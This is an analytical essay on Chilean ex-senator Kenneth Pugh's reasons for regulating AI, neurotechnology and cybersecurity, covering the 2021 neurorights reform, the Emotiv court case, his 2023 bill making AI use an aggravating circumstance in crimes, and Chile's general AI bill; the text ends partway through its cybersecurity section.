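# Kenneth Pugh's reasons for regulating AI and emerging technology

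## Kenneth Pugh, the Future Challenges committee and Congreso Futuro

Kenneth Pugh is a retired vice admiral of the Chilean Navy who represented the Valparaíso Region in Chile's Senate from March 2018 to March 2026. He worked mainly on cybersecurity and digital law. He is also mentioned in Chile's debates on artificial intelligence and on neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that record or alter nervous system activity.

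Pugh's reasons for wanting to regulate AI and emerging technology are harder to establish than his record of supporting regulation, because Chilean senators do much of their work in groups. Several senators sign one bill, a committee publishes a book under all its members' names, and the Senate helps run a large public conference with many speakers. Distinguishing Pugh's own views from his colleagues' takes some knowledge of these institutions.

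### From the navy to the Senate

Pugh trained as a naval weapons engineer specialising in electronics, and later took a master's degree in naval and maritime sciences with a focus on strategy. He became director of naval intelligence in 2010 and a vice admiral in 2012, according to Florida International University's conference biography, *Senador Kenneth Pugh (República de Chile)*. After retiring in 2014, he joined Fundación Piensa, a regional think tank.

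Some of Pugh's later arguments probably reflect his outlook as an intelligence officer, but his career is weak evidence of his motives. His statements about particular measures are better evidence, where they exist.

Pugh ran for the Senate in 2017 as an independent with the support of the centre-right party National Renewal. Chile divides seats among lists of candidates in proportion to each list's total vote, so a popular candidate can bring in a running mate. Francisco Chahuán brought in Pugh, who won his seat with a little over 14,000 votes. Pugh joined the defence committee at the start of his term, and that year he took part in passing a law that made October National Cybersecurity Month. His work on digital security began four years before he joined the committee that handles science and technology.

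Pugh decided not to stand again in the 2025 election. He said that he could have stayed but that it would not have been right, and that he hoped people would remember him for public policy.

### How a Chilean bill becomes law

A bill starts either as a message from the president or as a motion, which members of Congress introduce themselves. No more than ten deputies or five senators may sign a motion. Under the constitution, only the president may propose bills that create public agencies, change taxes or commit the state to new spending. A senator can therefore propose a new crime or legal definition, but has to persuade the government before Congress can set up a regulator.

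Each bill gets a bulletin number, and the last two digits mark its subject. Housing bills end in 14, science and technology bills in 19, and bills on constitutional and criminal law in 07. The bill goes first to a committee of the chamber where it began. The committee reports, and the whole chamber debates the general idea. If the idea passes, members propose amendments, the committee writes a second report, and the chamber votes article by article. Then the other chamber does the same. If the second chamber changes the text, the bill goes back to the first, and a mixed committee of deputies and senators tries to settle any remaining disagreements. The president then signs the bill or returns it with objections.

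The president can also speed up a bill by attaching an urgency to it. The middle grade, *suma*, nominally gives a chamber fifteen days. In January 2026 the floor list of the Senado de Chile (2026) included a technology transfer bill, number 16.686-19, with *suma* urgency. It had reached its second chamber and was waiting for the article-by-article vote. The Future Challenges committee had already written both a second report and a new second report on it, so even a bill with government support can go through committee more than once.

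Motions are often harder to pass because their sponsors cannot set the urgency. The September 2025 floor list of the Senado de Chile (2025) included a motion by Pugh and four other senators, Ossandón, Provoste, Araya and Kast. It was still in its first chamber six months before Pugh's term ended. A motion can have at most five signatures, and these five came from senators of different parties. The signatures don't show which senator wrote the text or whether they all backed it for the same reasons.

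### The Future Challenges committee before and after Pugh

The Senate's standing committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation examines bills like any other committee but, unusually, also tries to look beyond the current session. In a May 2025 presentation, ParlAmericas (2025), a network of parliaments in the Americas, described it as a permanent space for analysing global trends in technology, climate and society, and called it a regional leader. ParlAmericas compared it with bodies such as the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future, which responds to the government's report on the future with its own view.

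Much of this second job results in books. Senators invite academics to take part, and researchers at the Library of Congress help write and edit. One example is Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional's *Gobernanza Anticipatoria* (2024), a book on building foresight institutions in Chile, with prologues by senators Ximena Rincón, Juan Antonio Coloma and Francisco Chahuán. Rincón and Coloma chaired the committee in 2023 and 2024.

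Comisión Desafíos del Futuro's *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (September 2019) sets out the committee's case for acting on AI. Guido Girardi, then a senator, chaired the committee. The other members were Chahuán, Coloma, Carolina Goic and Alfonso de Urresti. José Rodríguez, an engineering professor and winner of a national science prize, coordinated a technical group made up mostly of computer scientists and engineers, with a neuroscientist and a philosopher.

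The group's main demand was a national strategy, and much of its argument was about opportunity. It wanted Chile to become a technological leader in the region but thought the country had too few specialists. Schools offered only scattered programmes in computational thinking, and start-ups often reproduced products that foreign suppliers already sold. The group also looked at the strategies of eight countries and found a common obstacle: researchers and companies struggle to get access to the data AI depends on, most of which come from citizens. It therefore described national AI strategies as social pacts, in which a country has to agree on what data its people will hand over and on what terms.

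The risks come later in the text, and four of them get separate treatment:

- AI will replace human labour at different speeds in different sectors, so the state should plan retraining around that timing.
- Systems that now optimise production could also take over decisions about people, including decisions people could make for themselves.
- Training data carry the biases of past human decisions. Without rules on which records are representative enough to use, algorithms could discriminate.
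- AI needs quick access to data, and this conflicts with privacy. A strategy would have to reconcile the two, partly through consent.

The third and fourth points come closest to a case for regulation in the ordinary sense. Elsewhere the group listed national security data and personal data among the things that AI could put at risk. National security is close to Pugh's own field, but that isn't enough to attribute the passage to him.

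Pugh had no recorded part in it. He was already a senator in 2019, but the list of committee members does not include him. *Chile tiene Futuro desde sus Territorios* (Comisión Desafíos del Futuro, 2022) lists the same five senators as members in early 2022. Pugh joined in March 2022, the month Girardi left the Senate, so the two never sat on the committee together. By then the committee had done its early work on AI and on neurorights, the proposed rights that protect a person's brain activity, brain data and mental life from technological intrusion. Pugh may have agreed with all of that work, but his joining later is not evidence that he did, let alone that he agreed for Girardi's reasons.

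Soon after joining the committee, Pugh took up a subject closer to his earlier work. In July 2022, he and Senator Ximena Órdenes presented a long-term cybersecurity strategy as committee members (Senado de Chile, *Cyber Chile Digital 2035*, 2022).

### Congreso Futuro

Congreso Futuro ("Future Congress") is a free public conference on science and ideas held in Chile every January. Girardi founded it in 2011. The most recent edition drew more than 65,000 people in person and 120 experts, including three Nobel laureates, according to *Guido Girardi* (2026), an interview on Marca Chile, the site that promotes Chile abroad.

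The Senate takes part through the Future Challenges committee, which organises the event with Fundación Encuentros del Futuro, where Girardi is executive vice-president. Regional governments and universities join them for the sessions outside Santiago. In May 2024 the committee and the foundation were preparing a protocol to coordinate their work, according to a headline in Senado de Chile's *Avanza nueva institucionalidad de prospectiva y desarrollo sostenible* (2024). Through the foundation, Girardi has kept a leading role in the conference since leaving the Senate, while different senators have chaired the committee.

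It is less clear how much the conference shapes legislation. Coloma, who chaired the committee at the time, told the opening session in 2025 that the Senate had wanted an open and free space for subjects beyond day-to-day politics, Semanario Local reported. Chahuán went further when he chaired the committee, describing the conference as a place that generates public policy and legislation (Mediabanco, 2023). Girardi told Marca Chile that Chile's leading position on neurorights is a direct result of Congreso Futuro, where the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste had warned about devices that could read and manipulate the mind. All three men helped to run the event, so they have some interest in its reputation. Girardi does name a specific speaker and subject, but nothing comparable connects Pugh's cybersecurity work to the conference, and that work began before he joined the committee.

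#### What Pugh said there

The only statement by Pugh at Congreso Futuro that can be found from 2023 onwards comes from the press conference at the Library of Congress that launched the 2025 edition in the Valparaíso Region. Mediabanco carried his remarks in a university press release. He first called talent the regions' most valuable asset and said the conference helped keep it from going to waste. He then said that humanity faces a "gigantic change" because of rapid digital transformation, and gave artificial intelligence, the previous year's theme, as an example of what it had affected. He said the 2025 edition would address what kind of humanity people want to be and go deeper into what he called sensitive subjects, such as children's early access to the internet and their digital rights.

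Pugh was loosely arguing that the change is very large, so the public should discuss where it leads before it has run its course. He also treated AI as one part of a wider digital transformation, which fits a senator who had spent most of his term on digital law. But he named no specific harm from AI and didn't ask for a law or defend one, so his remarks are also consistent with opposing every AI bill in Congress.

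The remark about children is more pointed, but it may reflect the programme more than Pugh's own priorities, since any senator launching that programme would have mentioned the subject. In November 2024 Congreso Futuro had launched a book on childhood in the digital age, which Mahia Saracostti edited for the foundation's public policy hub, as Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Congreso Futuro lanza nuevo libro sobre el futuro de la niñez* (2024) reported. The four foreign speakers at the Valparaíso session on 15 January 2025 included Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the British House of Lords who chairs the 5Rights Foundation and works on online regulation and children's rights in the digital environment.

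Others argued for regulation more directly that year. According to Semanario Local, another senator at Congreso Futuro 2025 spoke of leading the way towards "responsible regulation", with Chile as a pioneer in the ethical use of AI. In El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Congreso Futuro 2025 tendrá una jornada en Valparaíso* (2025), Fuad Hatibovic, research director at the University of Valparaíso, said that ethics was becoming very important for regulating social networks and information technologies. Chahuán is the senator who speaks for the committee in that article.

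AI was the central theme of the 2024 edition of Congreso Futuro, but no statement by Pugh from that edition can be found. Girardi and Rincón, who then chaired the committee, presented the programme to the press, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Autoridades y expositores compartieron las primicias de Congreso Futuro 2024* (2024).

### Since March 2026

Pugh has stayed in technology policy since his term ended on 11 March 2026. On 24 March the Universidad del Caribe in the Dominican Republic launched a Center for Citizen Cybersecurity, and Pugh presented a publication there on how Chile's cybersecurity law came about, according to the university. Molina, the centre's director, reported that Pugh also gave the university a copy of the Future Challenges committee's book on cybersecurity.

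Pugh also writes columns for La Tercera, whose author page introduces him as a former senator and an expert in cybersecurity and "digital power". They include "Del riesgo digital al poder digital" ("From digital risk to digital power") and "La IA que Chile sí puede gobernar", roughly "The AI that Chile *can* govern". The emphasis in the second title suggests that he thinks there is some AI Chile cannot govern. An earlier column on the same page is titled "Desafíos de la inteligencia artificial" ("Challenges of artificial intelligence").

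## The neurorights reform and the protection of mental integrity

In October 2020, Girardi, Goic, Chahuán, Coloma and de Urresti, all members of the Future Challenges committee, introduced two motions on neurotechnology. One proposed a constitutional reform, which became Law 21.383 a year later. The other, bill 13.828-19, would supply the detailed rules. Pugh joined the committee later and did not write either motion.

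Pugh spoke for the constitutional reform on the Senate floor in December 2020 and again in April 2021, and voted for it both times. Both speeches are in the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024). They are good evidence of his reasons because he was explaining his own vote, not presenting a committee's work. His votes are much weaker evidence, because the reform needed 29 votes and got 37 and then 39, from senators who gave quite different reasons.

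### From a ban to an instruction

Article 19 of the Chilean constitution lists fundamental rights. Before the neurorights reform, number 1 on that list already protected life and physical and psychological integrity. Number 4 protects private life and, since 2018, personal data.

The original motion would have added to number 1 a ban on any authority or individual using technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's integrity without due consent. Only a statute could have limited this right. This is close to the usual idea of mental integrity, which is a person's freedom from having their mental life altered or disturbed without consent.

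President Sebastián Piñera's government instead wanted a general principle that science and technology should serve people and respect their life and integrity. Girardi proposed a stricter rule than the original, a right to the "inviolability" of the brain that would let others access neural activity only with consent and in cases set by law. The science ministry and the senators' advisers then worked out a compromise.

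Law 21.383 requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect life and physical and psychological integrity. Legislators must regulate the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using it on people, and must "especially protect brain activity, as well as the information coming from it". The version Pugh voted for in April 2021 only required legislators to work towards that protection. The two chambers then disagreed, and a mixed committee's report reached the Senate on 21 September, as Senado de Chile's *Diario de Sesiones del Senado* (2021) records.

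The reform therefore became broader and weaker on its way through Congress. It covers all science and technology, and the title of *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial de la República de Chile, 2021) doesn't mention the brain. But it no longer contains the outright ban, and most of the protection now depends on later statutes. People can still go to court without waiting for those statutes, because the new text is in number 1, which Chileans can enforce through an urgent constitutional claim called a protection action.

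The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste told the committee that no country had protected brain activity in its constitution before. Reche Tello (2021), in *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología*, also calls Chile the pioneer in regulating neurorights.

### The companion bill

Bill 13.828-19 drew on five rights that Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering had proposed with a group of scientists called the Morningside Group:

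- mental privacy, which covers data about a person's brain
- personal identity and autonomy
- free will and self-determination
- fair access to cognitive enhancement
- protection from bias in algorithms and automated decisions

The bill looked more like medical device regulation by the time the Senate approved it in detail on 7 December 2021. Coloma described its contents in that day's debate (Senado de Chile, *Diario de Sesiones del Senado*, 2021). Makers would have to register a neurotechnology with the Public Health Institute, which could restrict or prohibit it. Anyone using a device on another person, even for a game, would need that person's free, informed and specific consent in writing. Installation would have to be essentially reversible. Producers and suppliers would be liable for damage without proof of fault. The bill also created crimes, such as using neurotechnology to stop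 people from voting.

Andrés Couve, the science minister and a neuroscientist, supported the bill but had a reservation about liability without fault. He said such liability is exceptional in Chilean law and could create an imbalance that would be hard to correct.

The bill passed with 26 votes and went to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate took no roll call and Pugh didn't speak, so his vote is unknown. He had told the Senate in April that he had contributed amendments to the bill. They might show which protections he cared about most, but he didn't describe them. No later vote on the bill can be confirmed as of December 2026, so the statute meant to put the reform into practice may still not exist five years after the reform.

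### Why the authors wanted rights first

The five senators set out their case in the 2020 motion, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies are spending billions on studying the brain, and knowing how something works brings more control over it.
2. Devices that connect to the nervous system already help people with deafness or Parkinson's disease. The same tools could let outsiders read mental information and manipulate it.
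3. The law holds people responsible because it assumes that they act freely. If a device can make people act without their will being involved, that assumption fails and the law needs a new basis.
4. Human rights have grown before in response to new threats. Privacy took its modern form after 1890, and data protection followed the spread of computers in the 1970s. Legislators should now do the same for the brain.

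The argument about responsibility is the most ambitious part, and probably the weakest. Courts already excuse people who act under coercion or during a seizure, and they still assume that people in general have free will. A person under the control of a brain implant could be one more exception. The law would need a new basis only if such control became common, and the motion's evidence falls far short of showing that. Its main example is an August 2020 demonstration in which Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, recorded a pig's neural activity while the animal moved around its pen.

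The motion also does not explain why Congress, even if the danger is real, shouldn't wait until the devices exist and then regulate what they actually do. Girardi tried to answer this on the Senate floor. He said that legislators had left digital platforms alone for too long, and that it was now almost impossible to control how they capture data. He added that Chile's digital television law was already obsolete when Congress finished it. Goic made a similar point about the personal data bill, which was still stuck in Congress while companies did what they liked with people's data.

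These are reasonable examples of the harm of acting late, but they are weaker evidence that acting early works, since a law written before the technology settles can also go out of date. Girardi also overstated how far the technology had come when he told senators that Neuralink had already built an interface that passes thoughts from one brain to another. That is far beyond the pig demonstration described in his own motion.

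### Pugh's two speeches

Pugh agreed most clearly about timing. On 16 December 2020 he said that legislation normally runs late, and that Congress had to be able to legislate beforehand in a field as important as artificial intelligence. He described the dilemma as how to pass broad legislation before the technological change happens. Scholars of technology call a fuller version of this problem the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators can shape a technology early on, before they know what it will do, but they have lost much of that power by the time they know. Pugh spoke about the loss of power but not the lack of knowledge.

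Pugh's account of what needed protecting differed from the motion's. He started with personal data, which he called "the first private property" that people are born with. He argued that because people own their data, others need their consent to use it. On this view, a brain interface is a new channel through which someone could take or tamper with that property. He then turned to his own field, cybersecurity, and said there can be no digital transformation without it, because the connection between brain and computer has to be safe.

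The reform's sponsors also discussed brain data, but mainly as an extension of human dignity. Pugh's ownership approach is easier to turn into law because rules on ownership and consent already exist, but it has the awkward implication that people could sell their brain data. Pugh didn't say whether he would allow such sales. Girardi wanted to treat neural data like a transplant organ, which nobody may trade, and Senator Rabindranath Quinteros said that even consent could not justify outside control of the mind for non-medical purposes.

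He was also imprecise about consent, saying that people would authorise a connection to their brain by consent "expressed tacitly". This may have been a slip of the tongue, since it fits poorly with the rest of his speech. Taken literally, it would give much less protection than the written consent in the later bill.

Pugh then said he didn't want a Big Brother or a police state that could read minds or, worse, insert a new "neural network of thought" so that everyone thought alike. He gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as the extreme case. Other senators had similar fears, and Jaime Quintana spoke after him about dictatorships using biometric bracelets. But only Pugh combined the fear of the state with a demand for secure systems, which fits his background as a former director of naval intelligence.

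The speech of 21 April 2021 was more about freedom. Pugh said that the reform would guarantee human liberty by protecting what is most valuable in people, their capacity to decide. He mentioned dignity once, saying that respecting people's dignity meant guaranteeing their liberty. He didn't use the term "mental integrity" in either speech. He came closest when he said that the reform protects the essence of the person, "their neurological part".

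He also addressed issues well beyond neurotechnology. He said that freedom of expression belongs to humans and not to machines, artificial intelligences or bots, so these must not intervene in social processes. He complained that people blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. In his view, there are no ethical algorithms, only ethical programmers who write good programs. Pugh worried that the people behind a machine would use it to escape responsibility, whereas the five senators worried in their motion that a person under a machine's control could no longer be responsible.

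Pugh's most demanding statement in either speech came near the end, when he said that Congress could not allow the deployment of automated systems that had not been properly regulated, because they would affect people's freedom. Taken literally, this would keep a new system off the market until legislators had dealt with it, a far stronger rule than anything in Law 21.383. He was probably speaking loosely, but the statement shows that he leaned toward caution when a technology's effects were uncertain.

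Pugh said he endorsed the motion, so he may have accepted all of it. In his own remarks, though, he supported early legislation, consent, and protection from devices that read or alter the mind. He didn't argue that brain interfaces undermine legal responsibility or mention fair access to cognitive enhancement, which worried Girardi a great deal. Like Girardi, he overstated the technology's progress, saying hackers could already read information from the brain and implant it there.

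### Objections to acting early

Some of the best objections came from senators who voted yes. Francisco Huenchumilla noted that the constitution already protected psychological integrity, and that courts in countries such as Colombia and the United States adapt existing rules to new circumstances. He wanted the committee to hear from constitutional lawyers. José Miguel Insulza first abstained because he shared these doubts. In April he asked whether Chile had the knowledge and technology to turn the reform into a sensible law that kept up with events, and the fate of the companion bill suggests that his concern was reasonable.

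Quinteros summarised a document from the University of Valparaíso that described the whole problem as new threats to old human rights. If that is right, Congress needed better enforcement more than new rights. Legal scholars have since taken up the issue. López Silva and Madrid (2022) examine the reform's conceptual and legal foundations in *Acerca de la protección constitucional de los neuroderechos*. In *Acerca de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral*, Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák critically assess whether brain activity needed its own constitutional protection.

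Another worry is that early rules could hold back useful research. Pedro Maldonado, a neuroscientist, told the committee that scientists did not yet know enough to give the complete list of a device's possible cognitive and emotional effects that the draft bill required. He thought this requirement would probably slow the development of neurotechnology. Eduardo Hebel, rector of the Universidad de La Frontera, said that Chile's law on patients' rights had already pushed clinical trials to other countries. Paulina Ramos, a lawyer at the Catholic University's bioethics centre, added that the interpretation of one article in existing law had almost entirely excluded people with disabilities from research.

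The precedent matters because people with neurological conditions have the most to gain from these devices, but it is mainly an argument against the companion bill, because Law 21.383 imposes no paperwork on scientists and Pugh's speeches don't commit him to any particular list of duties. Lorena Donoso, who teaches law and technology at the University of Chile, supported the compromise text because it was neutral between technologies. A broad constitutional principle does less than a detailed statute but is also less likely to go out of date.

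### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi, who co-wrote the reform, brought the case that tested it. After leaving the Senate, he bought an Insight, a wireless headset that the American company Emotiv sells to consumers for recording the brain's electrical activity. He used the free version of the service, which stored his recordings in Emotiv's cloud but didn't let him export them without a paid licence. He filed a protection action, arguing that Emotiv had exposed his brain data to risks such as hacking and unauthorised reuse. The company replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised users' data before using them for research.

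The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected his claim. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and ordered Emotiv to delete all the information it held about him. The judges also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. They found a breach of psychological integrity and privacy. They held that research on a user's data requires express consent, which a customer doesn't give just by accepting a product's general terms.

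The judges could probably have ordered the deletion under older law. The constitution had protected personal data since 2018, and Chile's 1999 data law already let people demand the deletion of data they had supplied voluntarily. The judges relied partly on privacy and on existing rules about scientific research. This supports the critics who saw the problem as new threats to existing rights.

Defenders of the reform can reply that information derived from brain activity now has its own constitutional status. This is a real but fairly narrow advantage, and it could matter most for anonymised recordings. Data protection law usually stops applying once nobody can link the data to a person, but Law 21.383 refers to information from brain activity without requiring such a link. A court could therefore protect anonymised recordings even where ordinary data law no longer applies.

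The case also fits Pugh's reasoning better than the motion's. The dispute was over who controlled Girardi's data and whether he had really agreed to their use, the concerns Pugh had started with in December 2020. Nobody claimed that the headset had changed Girardi's decisions or weakened his free will. However, Pugh's remark about tacit consent would have helped Emotiv.

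## The 2023 bill on crimes committed with artificial intelligence

In June 2023, two years after his speech against unregulated automated systems, Pugh introduced a much more modest measure with senators Luz Ebensperger, Ximena Órdenes, Ximena Rincón and Rodrigo Galilea. Their motion sought to punish crimes more severely when the offender uses artificial intelligence.

*Boletín N° 16.021-07*, by Pugh, Ebensperger and colleagues, gives the fullest set of reasons for regulating AI that carries Pugh's name. Pugh is listed first among the five signatories, so he may have led the work, though the others signed the same reasons.

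### The case for deterring misuse

The senators began by writing that digital technology was advancing faster than ever before, and that developed countries had sometimes had to "brake" it to gain time to study the consequences and update their laws. They didn't name any such country. Italy would have been a good example, because its data protection authority had acted against ChatGPT that March and the service went offline there for about a month. The senators instead mentioned an AI bill in Costa Rica that ChatGPT had written, and a speech that Denmark's prime minister had partly written with ChatGPT to show how new and dangerous the technology was.

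The senators then described AI as a general-purpose technology with many benefits, such as recommending routes and films, helping doctors diagnose diseases early, and searching astronomical data for supernovae. They also credited it with the arrests in "Operación Influencer", a police operation against carjackers who boxed in their victims' cars and posted about it on social media. This is the motion's only example from criminal justice, and it involves police using AI. The senators described no crimes committed with AI.

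The senators argued that because AI changes quickly and has uses in many fields, legislators would probably have to deal with each field separately. They thought it was more or less impossible, for the moment, to regulate AI "organically", meaning in one coherent law. They concluded that Congress should begin by protecting what matters most, people's rights, by deterring the use of AI in crime.

The senators wrongly cited the European Union as an example of regulating field by field. They wrote that on 11 May 2023 the European Parliament had voted for a draft regulation to ensure the ethical development of ChatGPT. In fact, two of the Parliament's committees voted that day, by 84 to 7 with 12 abstentions, for a negotiating position on the AI Act. The full Parliament didn't vote until 14 June. The AI Act covers AI systems across the economy, and the European Commission had proposed it in April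 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Members of the Parliament later added duties for the models behind chatbots. Europe was therefore attempting what the senators considered close to impossible, and they noted themselves that it wanted to be the first bloc with a comprehensive legal framework.

This mistake doesn't settle whether Chile could have done the same in 2023. The bigger problem is that the senators' remedy falls short of their aim. An aggravating circumstance is a fact that exposes an offender to a heavier sentence within the rules for that crime, so it only applies once someone has committed a crime. A company whose software unfairly rejects job applicants may violate their rights without committing a crime, and the motion wouldn't help those applicants.

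The argument about deterrence is also weak. Research generally finds that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does, and the bill would not help the police catch anyone.

### How it would change a sentence

The motion's single article would make committing a crime "through the use or by means of artificial intelligence" an aggravating circumstance, added as number 23 in article 12 of the Penal Code. Article 12 already lists some dangerous means, such as fire and poison.

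The Code divides prison terms into bands called degrees and tells judges how to move within and between them. Suppose that in June 2023 a swindler cheats a pensioner out of two million pesos, then about 2,500 US dollars. Fraud of that size carried a fine and between 541 days and three years in prison, which is one degree. Under article 67 of the Code, the prison term would then depend on the circumstances:

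- If there are no aggravating or mitigating circumstances, the judge can choose any term in the range.
- If there is one aggravating circumstance and nothing mitigating, the judge has to stay in the upper half, from 819 days to three years.
- If there are two or more aggravating circumstances and nothing mitigating, the judge may go up to the next degree, from three years and a day to five years.
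- If there are circumstances of both kinds, the judge weighs them against each other.

A clean record is a mitigating circumstance, so for many first offenders the use of AI would only cancel out that advantage.

The effect can be larger for bigger frauds. For a fraud of three million pesos, the penalty range covered two degrees, from 541 days to five years. Under article 68, a judge who finds one aggravating circumstance and no mitigating ones can't use the lowest degree, so the minimum would roughly double, to three years and a day.

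Accomplices would not always get the increase. Article 64 applies circumstances about the means of a crime only to people who knew of them when they took part. Someone who lent the swindler a bank account without knowing about the AI would be sentenced without the increase.

### One fraud with three tools

Now suppose that the swindler can choose between three ways of deceiving the pensioner:

1. He phones her in a cloned version of her grandson's voice. The AI does most of the deceiving, and she would probably not have believed him without it.
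2. He sends her an email that a chatbot drafted. This saves him time and may hide his bad writing, but he could have told the same lie himself.
3. He writes the email himself and runs a spelling checker over it. The AI adds almost nothing.

Read literally, the article could cover all three, because it doesn't define AI. The senators quoted two broad definitions in their reasons but put neither into the article. Chile's national AI policy defines AI as techniques that let a machine do tasks that usually require intelligence, such as reasoning or learning. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines it as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. A spelling checker that has learned from large amounts of text and recommends corrections arguably fits both definitions. So does a navigation app that a burglar follows to a house, since the senators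 list route recommendations as an example of AI.

A sensible judge would probably exclude the spelling checker, because the words "by means of" suggest that the AI has to play a real part in the crime, and the constitution requires criminal laws to describe expressly what they punish. But two judges could easily disagree about the drafted email, and the swindler's minimum sentence would be 541 or 819 days depending on the judge.

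The senators themselves describe AI as a general-purpose technology, which makes this worse. Fire and poison make a crime more dangerous almost whenever someone uses them, but a general-purpose technology doesn't. As more ordinary software includes AI, its presence becomes a weaker sign of how serious a crime was. Something like "using AI to impersonate a real person" would have been a better ground for a heavier sentence.

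### Narrower versions

In December 2023, the Puerto Rican legislator Matos García proposed almost the same aggravating circumstance in *P. de la C. 1961*, citing Chile's bill as an innovative response to the dangers of AI. Unlike the Chilean senators, he gave examples of the crimes he had in mind. Criminals were cloning relatives' voices to fake kidnappings, and altering people's photographs into explicit images to extort money from them.

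He then defined AI as the use of digital tools that can generate or manipulate sound, video or images to simulate a person's voice or appearance without permission. This would clearly cover the cloned voice but not the two emails. It is a strange definition of AI, because it seems to include ordinary photo editing and leaves out a program that writes thousands of personalised scam emails. But judges and offenders can see from it fairly clearly what earns the heavier sentence, which is more useful in a criminal code than an accurate account of the technology.

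Peru's case shows that defining AI isn't enough if the definition is too broad. In April 2025 the country made the misuse of AI "or similar or analogous technologies" a general aggravating circumstance, according to the law firm Osterling's *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial será agravante en la comisión de delitos* (2025). *Criminalidad en tiempos de ChatGPT* (2025), an article in the law journal *Forseti*, explains that an earlier Peruvian law already defined AI. But that law describes AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, which does little to distinguish voice-cloning software from a spelling checker. The word "misuse" may not help much either, since any use of a tool to commit a crime is a misuse.

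Chilean deputies had also proposed a narrower bill, 15.935-07, a month before Pugh's motion. Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Modifica el Código Penal para sancionar el mal uso de la inteligencia* (2023) records that it would have added AI to the Penal Code's articles on fraud. One clause covered people who make, program or use an AI to defraud someone, so it could have applied to the supplier of a scam tool as well as the swindler. The deputies didn't define AI either, but that mistake would have affected only fraud offences.

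No committee report or vote on Pugh's motion can be found. Matos García described it as pending in December 2023. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), by Carlos Amunátegui, Matías Aránguiz and Alejandro Jara of Chile's Catholic University, does not include it in a list of AI-related laws and bills. The list gives only examples, so the omission is weak evidence that the motion had stalled.

### The general AI bill

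On 7 May 2024, eleven months after the motion, President Gabriel Boric's government introduced a general AI law. Bill 16.821-19 borrows heavily from the European AI Act and sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. The science minister explained in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) that companies would classify their own systems.

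The bill would prohibit social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, real-time remote biometric recognition in public places. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order would face stricter duties. Fines could reach 20,000 monthly tax units, roughly 1.4 billion pesos. A 2025 slide presentation, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, assigns supervision to the personal data agency, in coordination with the National Cybersecurity Agency (ANCI). It also describes controlled spaces where small companies could test systems without facing sanctions.

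The bill and the motion hardly overlap, so someone could consistently support both. The bill is meant to protect people such as job applicants, whom the motion does not cover, and its duties would apply before anyone is hurt. But swindlers who use cloned voices are unlikely to comply with duties such as classifying their systems by risk, so criminal law would still have to deal with them.

They do conflict on whether Chile should have a general AI law. The Future Challenges committee, which Pugh joined in 2022, brought together more than 120 experts in 2023. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the committee held that Chile wasn't ready for a framework law and should look for existing rules that did not fit the new technology. This resembles the motion's reasoning, but it was the committee's position, not a statement by Pugh.

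Amunátegui and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument. They compare a framework law for AI to a "framework law of electricity". They point out that a chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists with surgery raises questions of medical liability, and they argue that the regulators who know those fields should handle them. They also doubt that anyone can sort a general-purpose model by risk in advance, because the same model can do both jobs. They would rather amend particular laws where there are gaps.

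This supports the senators' view that legislators should regulate AI one field at a time, but gives much less support to the article they proposed. Article 12 applies to crimes in general, so a new number 23 would be a general rule about AI, with the same consequence for fraud, threats and burglary. The deputies' fraud bill was closer to the senators' stated method than the senators' own motion.

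The main risk of going field by field is that Congress never gets to most fields. In the meantime, the Chilean state governs its own use of AI mostly through circulars, ethics codes and recommendations that create few strict legal duties, as Guerra (2026) found in *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, a report for the Library of Congress. Congress has made some progress on single issues. In July 2026, the deputies approved the general idea of a bill on deepfakes with 128 votes, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

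The general bill has been slow as well. The government amended it five times in the Chamber of Deputies, and by the time it reached the Senate it had shrunk from 32 permanent articles to 18. José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, then decided to replace the text. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous" and wanted to encourage investment and innovation, with the United States and Singapore as models (T13, *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley*, 2026). Experts warned that it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (Corvalán, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, 2026).

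The Future Challenges committee waited for the replacement, but the government didn't file it. In November 2026 the committee unanimously approved the general idea of the existing bill and sent it to the Senate floor, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. The committee provisionally gave senators and the ministry until 4 December to propose amendments. No floor vote had been reported by 5 December. The senators' doubts about a comprehensive law therefore look better founded for Chile than for Europe, where the AI Act became law in 2024.

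Pugh was a senator when the bill arrived from the Chamber, but he left office in March 2026, before the committee voted. No statement by him on the bill can be found.

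## Cybersecurity, digital sovereignty and Chile as an example

Pugh made his fullest case for regulating digital systems in his work on cybersecurity. AI is a fairly small part of it.

### Digital trust

In *Avances y desfíos digitales 2024*, a December 2023 slide presentation for Chile's municipalities, Pugh began by noting that the World Economic Forum had ranked cyberattacks among the main global risks in 2018 and cybersecurity failures among them in 2021. He said that risks to people and critical processes grow exponentially in cyberspace. To address these risks, he proposed a "digital contract" to provide legal certainty for the digital acts of the state, people, companies and connected devices, which he called "digital trust".

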